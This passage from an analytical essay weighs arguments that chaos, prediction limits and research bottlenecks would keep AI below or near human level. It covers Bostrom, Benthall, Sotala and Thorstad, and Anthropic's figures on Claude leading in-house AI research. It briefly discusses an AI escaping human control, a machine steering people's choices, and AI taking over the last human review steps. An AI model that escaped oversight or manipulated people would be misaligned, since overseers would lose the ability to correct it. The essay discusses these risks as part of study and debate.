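This test measures how much Stockfish gains from searching longer, which may be much less than another program could gain by using a different method. The four-hour search has the same flaws as the shorter ones, so a move that Stockfish misjudges at every depth never counts as a mistake. Guinn mentions that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. He replies that neural networks also stop improving after enough training or enough added layers. That is true of individual networks, but AlphaZero won because its design was different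 from Stockfish's.

He also concedes that small advantages can be decisive. He estimates that a player who finds a better move than the opponent only 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. Over 40 moves, such a player can expect to find two better moves, which is often enough to win.

The advantage grows again over several games. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about arguments of this kind, compares Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, about 2882, with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The usual rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of

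1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Guinn expects that people could hold their own against slightly better machines by using other machines as tools. Perhaps they could, but the people would then be relying on machines that had surpassed them.

### Benthall's four factors

Guinn's limits apply to any forecaster. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks a narrower question, which is how far a system could improve its own predictions by rewriting itself. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the growth of a machine's intelligence I by the equation

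dI/dt = O / R.

O is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and R, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard the machine is to improve. If the machine works on itself, O grows with its intelligence, I. If R stays constant, I grows exponentially, which is the intelligence explosion. Benthall points out that R might grow too, because a machine would make the easy improvements first. If O and R both increase in proportion to I, I grows at a constant rate.

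Suppose I starts at 1, O equals I, and time is in years. After ten years, I reaches about 22,000 if R stays at 1, but only 11 if R also equals I. Rising recalcitrance would therefore prevent an explosion, but it would not keep machines below people, because steady growth eventually passes any fixed level, including that of the cleverest human.

To find out whether R would in fact rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers part of what it means to be intelligent in any field. He models a predictor with Bayes' theorem,

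P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. Suppose a machine thinks it equally likely that rain makes the office worker go right 90 per cent of the time and that rain makes no difference, in which case she goes right 30 per cent of the time. On the next rainy evening she goes right. The probability that rain matters rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent.

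The machine could try to improve four things. It could calculate more accurately, but once it gets exactly 75 per cent it has no more accuracy to gain. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware, but it would only get 75 per cent sooner. It could start from a better prior than the fifty-fifty odds it held before the rainy evening, but Benthall says it has no intelligent way to choose one without evidence. Or it could get more data. If she went right on a second rainy evening, the probability would rise to 90 per cent, but the machine has to wait until it rains again.

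Benthall concludes that a system can improve its predictions only so far by modifying itself, and that further improvement requires faster hardware and better data, both of which depend on its surroundings. He thinks people who worry about such machines should pay more attention to who can collect and store data. He does not claim to have proved that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

Benthall's argument fits the Fragile Families contest, in which better methods probably could not have made up for what the data left out. It is less convincing as a general account of intelligence. Perfect accuracy is a limit, but real programs are far from it because they cannot examine every hypothesis and have to approximate. The prior is also easier to improve than he allows. Engineers build assumptions into a program's design, see how well it does, and build better assumptions into the next one.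 In his terms this is learning from data, but the data can come from experiments the machine runs on itself.

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, adds that a machine can get a great deal of data without waiting for new events. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's moves in old games and then looking them up. A machine could test itself the same way on the huge number of conversations already online. In mathematics and software, it can check many of its answers without outside help. So Benthall's limit is most severe for forecasts about particular people, since the machine cannot work out by thought alone what the office worker does when it rains.

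### How much room there is above us

A limit on prediction stops machines from surpassing people only if people are already near that limit. Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task that leave little room to improve on human ability. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, and others are so hard that nobody can do them well, like forecasting next month's weather. Chaos makes only some tasks that hard.

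A short reply to the argument from chaos, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, notes that the same reasoning would rule out human beings. We also have to predict the world to plan, and much of it is chaotic, yet we exist and make plans that work. A defender of the argument has to say that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. That is hard to establish, since it implies that human science is almost finished.

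Sotala looks for the missing evidence in studies of human experts. The Good Judgment Project asked volunteers to give probabilities for political events, such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile by a certain date. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects. On a Brier scale, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, they scored about 0.125 by the end of the first year, compared with 0.185 for the other volunteers. By the end of the second year, they had improved to 0.035. (Sotala uses a version of the scale that doubles these scores.) They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days away.

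If looking further ahead always required exponentially more work, a threefold difference between volunteers would be surprising. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on all their questions together, and Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than the other volunteers. Research on expert decisions suggests that people can handle only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. The human brain is also limited by things unrelated to the value of intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal, and it would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the brain size those limits allow.

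This evidence concerns forecasts made months ahead. Sotala also cites an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts did no better at long-range political forecasts than ordinary newspaper readers. Such forecasts may be too hard for anyone. On the shorter-range questions, the superforecasters did better than other people, which shows that ordinary human performance was well short of the limit, but their scores do not show how far a machine could surpass them.

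Sotala goes further and says that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks, but his support for this claim is much weaker. He found no minimum time apart from trivial physical limits, and the lack of a known minimum is poor evidence that an AI will become dominant that quickly.

### Steering instead of forecasting

An agent that can act on a chaotic system does not need to forecast it very far ahead. Guinn's object has a resting point near −0.966, because squaring that number and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.966 again. Any small deviation from this point nearly doubles each second, so the object will not stay there on its own. Suppose someone measures its position every second, to within a centimetre, and pushes it back by the deviation she sees. Each push leaves it at most a centimetre from the resting point, and a second later it is at most about two centimetres away. She can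 keep it there for years without ever pushing it more than three centimetres. If she had measured it only once, with the same instrument, and tried to calculate its later positions, she would have lost track of it after about 16 seconds.

Engineers can control some chaotic systems. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but engineers can hold it upright by vibrating it rapidly. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture that the mathematician John von Neumann gave around 1950: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Von Neumann was talking about the weather, which nobody controls yet, so this approach works only for someone with enough instruments and enough strength. Controlling which door an office worker leaves by is much easier, since anyone who wants the worker to use the left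 door can lock the right one.

Steering also has limits. The person pushing Guinn's object loses control of it if she stops watching for ten seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion wears off too. People, unlike pendulums, can also resist, and someone who suspects that a machine is steering her can make her choices by tossing a coin. But the machine would only need this kind of control if its success depended on what she did.

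### What self-improvement requires

To set off Good's intelligence explosion, a machine has to predict things like whether a new training method will reduce a program's errors, which it can usually test on a small scale. It would need people to supply chips and electricity, but companies already buy these without predicting everything their suppliers do.

Research could still slow down for reasons largely unrelated to predicting people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and doubts only that they would then improve at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass us. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one.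 Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but each unit of research came to achieve about an eighteenth of what it had at the start, so they had to put in far more labour and money.

Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, which found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. This resembles Guinn's result and is a serious problem for anyone who expects intelligence to grow as fast as hardware. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, each 400-point rise in a player's rating multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly improves its odds exponentially.

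The writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of the intelligence, then an AI twice as clever as the team that built it could design one only √2 times as clever as the team, or about 70 per cent as clever as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that the AI could simply copy itself and get 100 per cent. It adds that neither Good's argument nor Vinge's requires growth to continue forever. An AI could escape human control even if its intelligence eventually stopped growing.

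In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, published figures on how much AI contributes to its research. It rated its research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, meaning that it did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. It had not reached level 5 in any area. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, level 5 would require Claude to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy a solution without human help.

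All these figures come from Anthropic. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company produced them. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and it used its own product to rate that product's work. It says it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor measures like these, which would make later figures more credible.

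Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it measures who does the work and not how fast the research advances. The two can come apart because of a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the time and now takes none at all. The whole process would then be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times faster. That leaves out any time Claude saves on the tasks it only helps with, but it also ignores the time people spend supervising.

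According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law. Thorstad expects bottlenecks like this to slow any process of self-improvement, and he notes that a single one is enough. The limit on speed rises steeply, however, as the human share of the process shrinks. If machines could make 90 per cent of the process instantaneous, it could run ten times faster, and at 99 per cent it could run a hundred times faster. To remove the limit, machines would also have to take over the last human steps, such as reviewing code and deciding which problems to work on.
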